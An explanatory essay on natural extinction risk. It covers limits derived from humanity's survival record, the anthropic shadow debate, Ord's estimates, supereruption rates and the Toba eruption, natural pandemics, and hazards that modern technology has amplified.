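Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their limit with the extinction rates of mammals. Biologists measure these in extinctions per million species-years, so a rate of 1 means each species has a one-in-a-million chance of dying out per year. The highest fossil estimate the researchers cite is 1.8, or about a 1 in 5,600 chance of extinction per century. Another, for mammals of the last 66 million years, is 0.4, or 1 in 25,000 per century. Estimates from the family trees of living species are generally lower, at 0.2 to 0.4 for primates and 0.023 for mammals as a whole, but other scientists have criticised this method. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, argue that even the usual benchmark of 1 is substantially too high.

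All these rates are well below 1 in 870 per century, the upper limit set by our species' own record. The limit is therefore plausible but loose. If humans were typical mammals, the true risk would be at most a sixth of the limit, and perhaps far less.

The lifespans of other species also suggest that the natural risk is low. A table in *Extinctions and the impact of Homo sapiens* puts the average at about a million years for mammals and 11 million for invertebrates. Robinson and colleagues cite a survey in which the averages for different groups of mammals ranged from 0.8 to 6.3 million years, mostly between 2 and 4 million. An average of a million years means a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the total natural risk can't be much higher than this. Humanity's 200,000-year record cannot support such a low figure by itself, but the figure is reasonable given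 the lifespans of other mammals and the longer history of the genus *Homo*.

Humans are not typical mammals. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that we live almost everywhere, eat almost anything and are extremely numerous, which makes extinction less likely. Large bodies and long generations are sometimes associated with a higher risk, but it would be surprising if they outweighed the advantages of a population of 8 billion.

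Mass extinctions are much rarer than the limit. Five major ones and 13 others have occurred in the past 541 million years, an average of one every 30 million years. Even if every one would have killed all humans, the risk of human extinction would be only 1 in 300,000 per century.

If a mammal species lasts one or two million years and mass extinctions are 30 million years apart, most species must die out between mass extinctions. The usual causes are gradual changes in their surroundings, competitors, or other local troubles that would hardly threaten a species that lives on every continent. The mammal extinction rate therefore probably overstates our risk. The rate of mass extinctions could understate it, since a disaster might kill all humans without killing enough other species to count as a mass extinction.

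The researchers also checked whether any natural disasters happen more often than their limit allows for extinction. If such a disaster always killed everyone, the limit would be wrong. Asteroids wider than 5 km hit about once in 6 million years, and dangerous supernovae, or exploding stars, occur about once in 100 million, so both are rarer than the limit. Very large volcanic eruptions, however, happen every 17,000 years by one estimate, about five times as often as the 10% limit allows for extinction. (The researchers write that this rate also exceeds their most cautious limit, but 1 in 17,000 per year is slightly lower than 1 in 14,500.) Humans have lived through eruptions of this kind, so such eruptions probably rarely or never kill everyone.

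Our own species' survival may be biased evidence about the extinction rate, because we could not have observed our own extinction. Comparisons with other mammals matter because the lifespans of those species are much less open to this objection.

### What the limit leaves open

The true risk may be far below the limit of 1 in 870 per century. A rate a thousand times lower would make our survival even more likely, and a rate of zero always fits the evidence from survival best, because the only observation is that our species hasn't died out. To estimate how far below the limit the true rate lies, we need other evidence, such as impact rates or the lifespans of similar species.

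A relative likelihood shows how strongly the evidence favours one rate over another. To get a probability, we also need a prior, which is how probable we thought each rate was before seeing the evidence. The 10% cut-off therefore does not mean that there is a 10% chance of the rate being higher than 1 in 87,000 per year.

Suppose the annual extinction rate is either 1 in 87,000 or practically zero. The evidence favours the lower rate by 10 to 1, so if we start by thinking the two equally probable, we end up giving the higher one a probability of about 9%. If we start 99% sure of the higher rate, we still end up 91% sure of it. The starting point matters much less with the one-in-a-million cut-off. Someone who was 99% sure of a rate of 1 in 14,500 would end up giving it a probability of only about 1 in 10,000. This is why Snyder-Beattie and colleagues can call the higher limit almost certain,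 but the lower one only likely.

If we start by treating all yearly extinction rates as equally probable, the chance that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000 is 10%. The chance is less than 1% if we instead treat each tenfold range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100 as equally probable. This second prior is arguably more natural when we don't know even roughly how large the rate is.

The limit also applies only to extinction. For nearly all of the past 200,000 years, people lived by hunting and gathering, so there was no civilisation for a disaster to destroy. Our ancestors may have survived events that would cause a global collapse today, so our species' survival doesn't show how likely a permanent collapse is.

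Finally, the argument works only for hazards that are no more dangerous now than they were for our ancestors. Many have become less dangerous. Ord points out that humans lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of the last 200,000 years, when a change in that continent's climate might have threatened all of them. But modern life may have made some natural hazards worse, such as diseases that air travel can now spread.

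The record for new hazards is far too short to be reassuring. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. With that figure and the 10% cut-off, the same formula rules out only a yearly chance of extinction higher than about 1 in 35.

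## Whether our survival is biased evidence

However dangerous the past was, anyone who studies it belongs to a species that survived. Our long survival might therefore not show that the danger was low, since we could not have observed our own extinction. Similarly, a historian who interviewed only the soldiers who came home would underestimate how deadly a war had been. This bias is called an observation selection effect when cases are missing because they left nobody to observe them.

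Our species has survived for 200,000 years, which suggests that the risk of natural extinction is at most about 1 in 870 per century. If our survival is biased evidence, this limit is weaker.

### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) tries to calculate how large the bias is. The title refers to the disasters we can't find in our past because they would have prevented our existence.

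Suppose a huge volcanic eruption has a chance P of happening in a given period, and humanity has a chance Q of surviving it. Ćirković and colleagues use P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. Now imagine 1,000 planets like ours. Half of them have no eruption. The other 500 do, and people survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and the inhabitants of 50 of them, or 1 in 11, find an eruption in their past. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. In general,

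true chance ÷ share of survivors with a disaster in their past = (1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q

This ratio grows as the disaster gets deadlier. If only 1% of species survived the eruption, the ratio would be about 50. If none survived, nobody would ever find such an eruption in their past, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives us no basis for confidence about events that would certainly wipe us out. In an earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), Ćirković points out that we could never find traces of a large catastrophe that happened yesterday, even though we could expect one tomorrow.

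The bias should be strongest for the recent past, because life may need tens of millions of years to recover from a mass extinction. Ćirković and colleagues plotted Earth's known impact craters by age and size and found no very large recent ones, as they expected. But very large impacts are so rare that we would probably see the same gap without the bias.

### What the Earth's age can show

Five years earlier, in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had asked how often something destroys or sterilises a whole planet, and looked for evidence that the bias could not affect. For many imaginable disasters, they could look at other planets. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, for example, and we would still be here to notice if another planet had.

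We can't estimate the risk of vacuum decay by looking for other planets it has destroyed. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so the light from a planet's destruction would reach us at the same moment as the decay itself. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

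If vacuum decay struck each region of space once every billion years on average, a planet that formed 4 billion years before Earth would be e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to produce observers before the decay struck as a planet that formed when Earth did. Most observers would then live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. This comparison assumes that observers take equally long to evolve on both planets, but it doesn't require knowing how long, because that time cancels out.

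Tegmark and Bostrom used an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date to calculate that the average time between such events is more than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, and more than 1.1 billion years at 99.9% confidence. The 1.1-billion-year limit corresponds to a risk below about 1 in 11 million per century.

The physicist Adrian Kent found a flaw in applying this to other disasters. *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (Kent 2005) explains that an asteroid can destroy only a planet that already exists. Every planet therefore faces the same risk during its first 4.6 billion years, whenever it formed, so we can't infer the risk from the formation date. Vacuum decay is different because it would also stop new planets from forming. In the longer version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes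 and rely on the date only for vacuum decay.

Even there, the limit applies only to events that permanently sterilise a planet. A disaster that killed every human but left insects alive could be far more common.

### How long a species takes to produce observers

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the bias could undermine their own limit on human extinction. A species can work out how long it has existed only after it has developed something like language, writing and science, a stage they call observerhood. If that always takes a very long time, every observer will find a long record of survival, even if the danger is high. They modelled the wait in four ways:

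- a single chance event that is equally likely in any year, such as a mutation that makes language possible
- a single chance event that becomes more likely with time, for instance because the population grows
- several chance events that have to happen in order, such as advances in tools and culture
- a fixed wait, with no element of chance

In each model, they worked out how well different extinction rates predict a record of 200,000 years, counting only species that reach observerhood. In the simplest model, the likelihood of a yearly extinction rate *m* is

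((θ + *m*) ÷ θ) × e^(−*mt*) − (*m* ÷ θ) × e^(−(*m* + θ)*t*)

where *t* is the length of the record and θ is the yearly chance of the event that produces observers. If this event usually comes quickly, the result is almost the same as the uncorrected e^(−*mt*). If it is extremely slow, the result approaches (1 + *mt*) × e^(−*mt*). The table shows the highest extinction rates that survive each cut-off.

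| Average wait for observers | Yearly limit, 10% cut-off | Yearly limit, one-in-a-million cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,500 |
| 20,000 years | 1 in 79,000 | 1 in 13,600 |
| 200,000 years | 1 in 58,000 | 1 in 12,300 |
| Billions of years | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 12,000 |

Even in the last row, the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. At the 10% cut-off, the limit per century rises from 1 in 870 to about 1 in 510.

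The effect is small because the survivors of a very dangerous history would usually find that it had been short. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years, while observers take a million years on average to appear. Nearly every such species dies out before producing observers. The few that do produce them almost all do so within a few thousand years, because hardly any last longer. Their scientists would typically find a record about 1,000 years long, so a record of 200,000 years would still be strong evidence that the danger was much lower.

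If a species must go through several slow steps to become an observer, each step adds roughly one average species lifespan to the typical observer's survival record. At an extinction rate of 1 in 14,500 per year, the average lifespan is 14,500 years, so a record of 200,000 years would be typical if there were about 14 slow steps. Of the species that completed these steps, fewer than one in a trillion would then do so within their first 10,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it unrealistic to be so sure that observers come late.

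The 10% limit, 1 in 87,000 per year, is easier to undermine. At that extinction rate, two or three slow steps are enough to make our survival record typical. In the model with several steps, two very slow ones weaken the limit from about 1 in 870 per century to about 1 in 380, and three weaken it to about 1 in 300.

Our survival is weakest as evidence if observers always take a fixed time to appear. If that time is exactly 190,000 years, every species with observers has lasted at least that long, and only the last 10,000 years of our record are evidence about the danger. The 10% limit is then 2.303 ÷ 10,000, or about 1 in 4,300 per year, which allows a risk of more than 2% per century.

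### The 1-in-200-million argument

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject the assumption that observers always take a fixed time to develop. Suppose humans faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year and needed 200,000 years to become observers. The researchers put the chance of lasting that long at 1 in 200 million. (It is closer to 1 in 485 million, which slightly strengthens their case.) If we allow for survival that unlikely, we should also allow for a species developing science within 10,000 years. Unless that is even less likely, most observers would belong to fast-developing species and would see only a short record of survival. The researchers think it would be exceptionally overconfident to put the chance of such rapid development below 1 in 200 million.

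The comparison is fair, but a chance that low is less absurd than it sounds. If science depends on nine independent developments, each with a 1 in 10 chance of happening within the first 10,000 years, the chance of all nine happening in that time is 1 in a billion.

The argument is also much weaker at lower extinction rates. At a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year, a species has a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years, so surviving that long doesn't take great luck. Most observers would then have long records, provided the chance of rapid development is much lower than 10%, which it almost certainly is. The argument therefore supports the cautious limit of 1 in 145 per century well, but gives little support to the limit of 1 in 870.

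The researchers cite early human behaviour as evidence that the timing could have been different. Symbolic art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but signs of them in parts of Africa date back as far as 164,000 years. This gap of more than 100,000 years between groups counts against a strict timetable for art and tools. It is weaker evidence about science, which none of these groups developed until very recently.

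### The case against the shadow

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that all these corrections are a mistake, because the biased record and the fact of our survival affect the estimate in opposite directions, and the two effects cancel out.

Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each huge eruption, but we don't know whether eruptions happen in half of all periods or in 1 in 11. We look back over eleven periods and find one eruption. The probability of surviving that long is 39% at the lower rate and 0.14% at the higher one, so our survival favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Among survivors, though, a record with exactly one eruption is more common at the higher rate (39%) than at the lower one (10%), which favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1. Together, these favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. We would get exactly the same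 answer by counting the eruptions and ignoring survival.

Thomas thinks Ćirković and colleagues take account of the 4 to 1 but forget the 280 to 1. Thomas compares our situation to tossing a coin near a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads. If the dog stays quiet, there were probably fewer heads than usual. But once we have counted the heads, we learn nothing more from the dog's silence about whether the coin is fair.

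One objection to treating our survival as evidence that natural catastrophes are rare is that we could not have observed our own extinction. Thomas replies by imagining Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth from a planet with no extinction risk. Jill could have found that humanity had died out, while Jack, who lives on Earth, could not. But they can both know the same facts about the Earth's history. If Jill should conclude from those facts that eruptions are rare, so should Jack, because their conclusions should depend on the evidence they have, not on evidence they might have had.

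If a historian interviews soldiers who came home from a war, their survival is misleading evidence about how dangerous it was, because the historian would have found some survivors however deadly the war was. If the historian had picked a hundred recruits at random before the war and all of them had come home, that would be good evidence that the war was fairly safe. Thomas makes the same point about people who live to 100 on a Mediterranean diet.

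This reasoning removes the correction from all four observer models. The models assume that humans became observers and use only the length of our record as evidence. But humans were less likely to become observers if extinction is likely, so the fact that we did is also evidence. When Thomas includes it, the original limit holds again, even if the wait is fixed. The same approach gives a stricter limit on vacuum decay because it uses the universe's full age of 13.7 billion years. The average time between events must then be above 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence, instead of 2.5 billion.

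### Russian roulette and other replies

Participants in *Anthropically Blind*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, debate a similar problem. A player faces two rounds of Russian roulette with one bullet and an unknown number of chambers, and can take a smaller prize by stopping after the first. One commenter suggests that surviving the first round gives the player no useful information, because only a survivor could use it. Another replies that surviving at least rules out a gun with a single chamber.

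In Russian roulette with one bullet, a player survives one shot half the time if the gun has two chambers and five-sixths of the time if it has six, so survival favours six chambers over two by 5 to 3. Someone deciding before the game what to do after surviving the first round would make worse decisions if they ignored this, which is a good reason to treat survival as evidence.

Another commenter defends the anthropic shadow with a game in which the player dies only if several coins all land the wrong way. With two fair coins, the chance of death on the next toss is still 1 in 4, however many times the player has survived. The critic agrees with the calculation but points out that it would be the same if the unlucky combination revealed a diamond instead of killing the player. The risk can still be large after several near misses, but not because we are unable to observe our own deaths.

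### When the answer depends on who "we" are

The anthropic shadow is harder to dismiss if there are many inhabited planets. Some species will then survive eleven periods whichever eruption rate is right, so it is less clear that survival on our planet should surprise us. Whether it should depends on how we should form self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when we are.

One approach is to reason as if we were picked at random from a group of observers, known as the reference class. If this group contains only observers who have reached the same point in their planet's history as we have, everyone in it has survived. The 280 to 1 therefore no longer applies, and the remaining 4 to 1 favours the higher eruption rate, as the anthropic shadow implies. If the group includes everyone who ever lives on any of the planets, survival counts as evidence again. In the eruption example,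 the evidence then favours the lower rate, provided that populations stay about the same size. Another approach, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to possibilities in which more observers exist, which restores the full 72 to 1.

So the shadow can exist, but only with a very particular choice of reference class, and it isn't clear how to apply that choice outside a simplified example. A species might count as being at "the same point" as us if its planet is equally old, or if it invented writing equally long ago.

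Thomas's argument assumes that we should match our beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will exist, a principle that *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) defends. It also assumes that "I am Jack" and "I am Jill" are equally likely before either knows which is true. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that no rule for purely self-locating beliefs is rationally compelling. If that is right, Jack may not be obliged to agree with Jill, but nobody is obliged to adopt the reference class that produces the shadow either. Thomas adds that even someone who allows unequal probabilities needs a reason to think that Jack's being Jack has any bearing on how often volcanoes erupt.

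Thomas has the better case. The correction would matter most if observers needed an almost fixed time to develop and we also had to ignore the evidence from our own survival, but there is little reason to believe either assumption.

### Evidence that escapes the bias

We can avoid much of the dispute by using evidence that would look the same whether or not our ancestors had been lucky. Ćirković and colleagues accept that the anthropic shadow mainly affects hazards whose frequency scientists estimate from traces on Earth. It affects estimates for exploding stars less, for example, because astronomers can count them in other galaxies.

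Telescope surveys avoid almost all of this bias. Telescopes can find an asteroid that crosses the Earth's path today whether or not another one hit us long ago. The estimated number of large near-Earth asteroids, and the impact rate calculated from their orbits, therefore don't depend on our having survived. Ćirković and colleagues agree that such searches are now more important than counting craters on Earth, though they think it faintly possible that surveys have missed a population of large, dark objects.

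Lunar craters provide an independent check, because asteroids that hit the Moon do us no harm. Ćirković and colleagues are less satisfied with this evidence, because scientists can't date large numbers of lunar craters precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusually heavy bombardment about 4 billion years ago. The craters also show an average impact rate, which could hide short bursts. A burst heavy enough to have wiped out our ancestors would probably have left extra craters on the Moon too, and we wouldn't be here to see them, so the absence of a recent burst is not entirely free of survival bias. These problems affect estimates of rare bursts much more than estimates of the ordinary impact rate.

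The extinction of other species is the best check on the limit for natural causes as a whole. Whether an extinct antelope species lasted 100,000 years or 5 million made no difference to whether humans would evolve, so the fossils of such species include short-lived species as well as long-lived ones. They suggest that a typical mammal species has about a 1 in 5,600 chance, or less, of going extinct in a century. That is far below even the limit of 1 in 300 that comes from three slow steps.

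This evidence is weaker for disasters that would strike all mammals. One that killed every mammal 20 million years ago would have killed our ancestors too, so we would not be here to find it in the fossil record. But a disaster just severe enough to wipe out humans would usually leave many other species alive, and such disasters could have happened many times in the past without preventing our evolution. If they were common, the fossil record should contain far more mass extinctions than it does.

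## Volcanoes, pandemics and the total natural risk

No other natural hazard has a catalogue like the one that lowered the estimated risk from asteroids. Geologists know where many of the largest eruptions happened, but not when the next one will come, and biologists can't list every disease that might spread to humans. For these hazards, the risk in the coming century is still roughly the long-run average, unless modern life has changed it.

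### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Wiblin and colleagues go through each figure in their interview, and the total comes from AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020).

| Hazard | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next century |
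|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1 million |
| Very large volcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1 billion |
| All natural causes together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics (grouped with human-made risks) | 1 in 10,000 |

Volcanoes make up about 99% of Ord's estimate of the total natural risk. Including pandemics would double that total, but Ord groups them with the human-made risks. He thinks our long survival is weaker evidence about their risk, because modern life may have made them more dangerous. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the figures show only the right order of magnitude.

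The figure for exploding stars is so low partly because astronomers can check for them in advance, though less thoroughly than for asteroids. A supernova close enough to be dangerous, within about 30 light years, happens about once in 100 million years, which is a chance of 1 in a million per century. None of the stars that close seems to be near the end of its life. A nearby supernova would harm us mainly by damaging the ozone layer, and people could protect themselves from the extra ultraviolet light.

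Gamma-ray bursts can do similar damage from farther away, because they send their energy out in two narrow beams. A beam that carries the same energy but covers a quarter of the area of sky is dangerous at twice the distance, so it endangers twice the volume of space. Ord therefore seems to have been mistaken when he told Wiblin and colleagues that the width of the beams makes no difference to that volume. Bursts are still a very small risk, since a dangerously close one happens only about once in 170 million years.

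### Why volcanoes rank a hundred times higher than asteroids

We can work backwards from Ord's volcanic and asteroid figures, which Ord doesn't derive from a formula, to see how often each event would cause an existential catastrophe. Ord puts the chance of a supereruption, the largest kind of explosive eruption, at about 1 in 200 per century. An existential risk of 1 in 10,000 then implies that about 1 supereruption in 50 would cause an existential catastrophe. The chance that an asteroid or comet wider than 1 km will hit us in the next century is about 1 in 110,000, so Ord's 1 in a million implies that about 1 in 9 of these impacts would cause one. The volcanic risk is higher because a supereruption is about 550 times as likely as an impact, even though an impact is five or six times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe if it happens.

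Most of this difference comes from the asteroid surveys. If astronomers had found no asteroids, the chance of an impact would be about 1 in 6,000, and the same calculation would give an existential risk of 1 in 54,000. The risk from volcanoes would still be higher, but only by a factor of about five.

Nobody can rule out eruptions in the same way, because scientists have never observed the build-up to a supereruption. In Ord's example, large amounts of magma are moving under Yellowstone, the site of several supereruptions in the western United States. Scientists might think there is at least a 10% chance of disaster within a century, but they can't say whether it will come in one year or seventy.

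In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a report by the research organisation RAND for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic. They expect weeks or years of warning before an eruption, which might be enough time to evacuate people and store food. But the absence of warning signs today rules out an eruption for a few years at most, not for a century.

One of Ord's recommendations, listed in the EA Forum's *Supervolcano*, is to find every place where a supereruption has happened. Geologists have identified 47, according to Willis and colleagues, but erosion and later deposits have destroyed or buried the traces of others. A complete list would improve estimates of how often supereruptions happen, but wouldn't show that the next hundred years are safe.

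### How better data raised a natural risk

A supereruption throws out at least a trillion tonnes of material, about a hundred times as much as Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines did in 1991. Volcanologists measure the size of an eruption by its magnitude:

M = log₁₀(mass thrown out, in kg) − 7

A trillion tonnes is 10¹⁵ kg, which gives a magnitude of 8. Each step up the scale means ten times as much material.

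A 2004 estimate based on 42 supereruptions from the past 36 million years put the average interval between supereruptions at 45,000 to 714,000 years. Its main weakness was that many old eruptions must be missing from the record, which makes the interval look too long. In *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018) used a database of 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years, a shorter but more complete record.

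Even this record has gaps, because older eruptions are harder to find. Graphs of the running total of known eruptions get steeper towards the present, whereas they should rise in a straight line if eruptions happen at a steady rate and geologists have found them all. For each size of eruption, Rougier and colleagues therefore used only the period in which the record seemed complete. For most sizes this was roughly the last 2,000 years, but the largest eruptions are so rare that the team had to use all 100,000 years.

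Volcanologists also tend to round magnitudes to whole numbers, so the researchers centred their eruption classes on these values, much as Harris and Chodas moved their boundaries for asteroids. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to the eruption rates across all sizes.

One estimate is that a supereruption happens every 17,000 years on average, with a 95% range of 5,200 to 48,000 years. That implies about a 1 in 170 chance of one in the next century, with a range of 1 in 480 to 1 in 52.

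The estimate partly depends on eruptions that nobody has found. The database has only four eruptions with magnitudes between 7.5 and 8.5, about a third of the number the curve predicts. Rougier and colleagues think around eight more have yet to be identified, or fewer if geologists have underestimated the size of some known ones. The curve would be unreliable if the largest eruptions had a different cause from smaller ones, but Willis and colleagues know of no evidence that they do.

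Ice cores support the shorter interval. Eruptions release sulphur, and a layer of it in the ice of both Greenland and Antarctica is a sign that an eruption affected the whole world. According to Willis and colleagues, Jiamei Lin and others found three apparent supereruptions from between 60,000 and 9,000 years ago, and calculated an average interval of 14,300 years. Geologists have matched only one of the three to a known supereruption, that of Taupō in New Zealand.

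This method measures sulphur, though, not the amount of rock erupted. The 2022 eruption of Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai in the Pacific was nearly as powerful as Pinatubo's but released only about 2% as much sulphur. Some of the eruptions recorded in the ice may therefore have been smaller than a supereruption but unusually rich in sulphur. Sulphur is probably the better measure of the danger to people far away, because it does most to cool the climate.

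Better data thus lowered the estimated risk from asteroids but raised the estimated risk of a supereruption. The risk of extinction didn't rise in the same proportion, because the more often supereruptions happen, the less deadly each must have been for humans to have survived them all. If they happen every 17,000 years, our species has lived through about twelve in 200,000 years. With the 10% cut-off used for the survival limit, that rules out a chance of extinction above about 18% per eruption. If they happened every 714,000 years, our species would probably have met none, and we could infer very little from its survival about how deadly they are.

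This reasoning doesn't apply to civilisation. The last supereruption that geologists have identified, at Taupō, was about 26,500 years ago, long before anyone farmed.

### Whether Toba nearly ended humanity

The eruption of Toba, on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, is the best test of how humans cope with a supereruption. About 74,000 years ago, it threw out around ten times as much material as the smallest supereruption. Ash fell on up to 4% of the Earth's surface, including much of southern Asia.

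An eruption of this size kills nearly everyone within about 100 km through fast, extremely hot flows of gas and rock. The danger to the rest of the world is a winter like the one after a large impact, caused mainly by sulphuric acid droplets in the stratosphere.

Sparks (2022), in *Supervolcanic eruption*, reports an estimated cooling of 3 to 5°C for several years after the Toba eruption, and the claim that the eruption nearly drove humanity extinct. The claim was based on human DNA, which shows signs that our ancestors' numbers once fell very low, apparently around the time of the eruption. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that on closer study the dates don't quite match.

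Other evidence counts against a near-extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite sediments from Lake Malawi that show no severe volcanic winter in East Africa, and archaeological sites in South Africa where people thrived before and after the eruption. The sediments reflect the average climate over decades, so a few terrible years might not show up in them. But people also seem to have survived in India, much closer to the volcano.

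The DNA of other great apes is more informative. A volcanic winter that killed nearly all humans should have hit them hard too, but most show no collapse in numbers then. The possible exceptions are eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans, which live on the same island as the volcano. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that humans are also less likely to have survived only by extraordinary luck, since there is little sign that other species nearly died out.

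Newer climate simulations show less cooling. An older one produced 8 to 17°C, but a more recent one gives less than 4°C in the parts of Africa where people lived. Estimates range from 0.8 to 18°C, mainly because nobody knows how much sulphur reached the stratosphere or how large the resulting droplets grew. Large droplets cause less cooling because they fall sooner and reflect less light for their weight.

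The amount of debris an eruption throws out is a poor guide to how much it cools the climate. According to Inquirer's *Volcanic 'super-eruptions' more frequent than thought*, Mount Agung in Bali threw out a billion tonnes in 1963 and cooled the world by 0.2 to 0.3°C for about a year. Toba was 10,000 times bigger, so it would have cooled the world by thousands of degrees if cooling rose in proportion to debris. Rougier suggests in the same report that Toba may have produced roughly as much debris as the Chicxulub impact, though with a "huge amount of uncertainty", yet no wave of extinctions is known to have followed Toba.

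Toba is therefore better evidence that humans can survive a supereruption than that it nearly wiped them out. But it is a much poorer guide to how a supereruption would affect 8 billion people who depend on farming. Willis and colleagues estimate that the cooling and loss of food could kill hundreds of millions to billions of people, but they have little confidence in this range because hardly anyone has studied the question rigorously. The damage would also depend on where the eruption happened. A supereruption in the central United States might bury 95% of the country's maize and soybean farmland, which grows about 30% of the world's supply of each.

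Flood basalts are far larger than supereruptions, and scientists link several to mass extinctions. They happen every 20 to 30 million years, so the chance of one beginning in the next century is about 1 in 250,000. Even if one did begin, it would probably develop far too slowly to kill everyone within the century, because flood basalts pour out lava over hundreds of thousands of years.

### Natural pandemics

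Disease has killed a larger share of humanity in recorded history than impacts or eruptions have. According to Wiblin and colleagues, the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 3 to 6% of the world's population, and the Black Death killed 25 to 50% of Europeans. The diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas may have killed up to 90% of the people there. But none of these came close to killing all of humanity.

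In *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk* (2018), David Manheim argues that our species' 200,000 years of survival is poor evidence that natural diseases pose little extinction risk. For most of that time, people lived in small groups with little contact between them. A disease that killed everyone in one group would have had nobody left to infect and would have left hardly any trace for archaeologists to find. Such diseases could have appeared many times without threatening the species. Today the same disease could start in a crowded city and reach every continent by air within days.

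New diseases may also appear more often than they used to. Many come from animals, and today's larger human population has more contact with wildlife and keeps far more livestock, often crowded together on factory farms where infections spread easily. There may therefore be more dangerous diseases than in the past, and each one may be able to reach more people.

Ord accepts part of this but thinks other changes reduce the risk. People now understand how infections spread, have antibiotics and quarantine, and live in many more places, some very remote. Evolution favours germs that spread well, and killing the host often doesn't help them spread, so a natural disease is unlikely to be both extremely contagious and deadly to almost everyone. Ord isn't sure whether the changes raise or lower the risk overall, and puts the risk from natural pandemics at about the same level as the risk from all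 other natural hazards combined.

Nobody has described a convincing way for a natural disease to kill everyone by itself. Such a disease would have to reach almost every community on Earth and kill or sterilise almost everyone it infected. A pandemic could more plausibly contribute to extinction by weakening a world already suffering from war or famine.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede that modern travel could let a disease that once threatened a single region threaten everyone. They reply that if the risk is now far above their limit, most of it must come from modern conditions. For example, suppose natural diseases once posed a risk of 1 in 870 per century, the most that the limit allows, and the risk today is 1 in 290. The risk has then tripled, and two-thirds of it is due to human changes. If the original risk was lower, the human share is even larger.

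They also use the limit to test more alarming claims. If natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out every year, modern conditions must have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under the stricter limit based on the whole genus *Homo*.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't refute Manheim. Both sides can agree that the risk may be much higher than in the past, and the reply only concerns how much of it to classify as human-made. That classification affects how natural risks compare with human-made ones, but not how dangerous a pandemic is.

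More moderate claims also pass the test much more easily. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per year is almost 10% per century, which hardly anyone believes, but a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century is already within the 1 in 870 limit and only ten times Ord's estimate. Cities, farms and aircraft could plausibly have increased the risk tenfold, since a disease that could once reach a few hundred people can now reach billions. Ord's figure for natural pandemics therefore has much weaker support than his figure for asteroids.

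### Other hazards that modern life has changed

New technology can make a harmless natural event dangerous, as it has with solar storms. In 1859, a burst of particles and magnetic energy from the Sun disrupted telegraph systems. Storms this strong are estimated to happen once every 100 to 500 years, so our species has lived through between 400 and 2,000 of them. We can't use that record to estimate the danger today, because these storms damage power lines and satellites, which our ancestors didn't have.

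A repeat of the 1859 solar storm could cost trillions of dollars, and repairs might take years. Stronger storms struck in 660 BC, AD 775 and AD 994. Studies of the damage don't suggest that civilisation would collapse, but they have focused on economic losses and haven't examined that possibility closely.

Nuclear weapons have made some small natural events more dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that a country might mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Objects that explode with the force of a nuclear weapon arrive every few years or decades, and seven are known to have led to some kind of military reaction between 1990 and 2018. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with American missile-warning radars, and officers suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming them before an attack.

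Nobody knows how likely such a mistake is to start a war, but even a small chance would matter. Seven incidents in 28 years is a rate of 25 per century. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of starting a nuclear war, the total chance over a century would be 1 in 40,000, higher than the chance that an asteroid wider than 1 km will hit Earth in that time. The asteroid catalogue gives little protection because it includes very few objects as small as those in these incidents. Most of the danger comes from the weapons, however, so it makes more sense to count this as a nuclear risk than as an asteroid risk.

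Dependence on trade has a similar effect. In 2010 a fairly small eruption in Iceland stopped air traffic over much of Europe for several days. Eruptions about a tenth the size of a supereruption happen once or twice every thousand years, and one near a major shipping route or centre of computer-chip production could disrupt industry around the world. In the online discussion *Supervolcanoes tail risk has been exaggerated*, one commenter objects that Ord's figures mean very little because they treat each hazard in isolation. Where an eruption happens, how vulnerable people are and how they react can matter more than its size, and a simultaneous war or other crisis could make its effects far worse.

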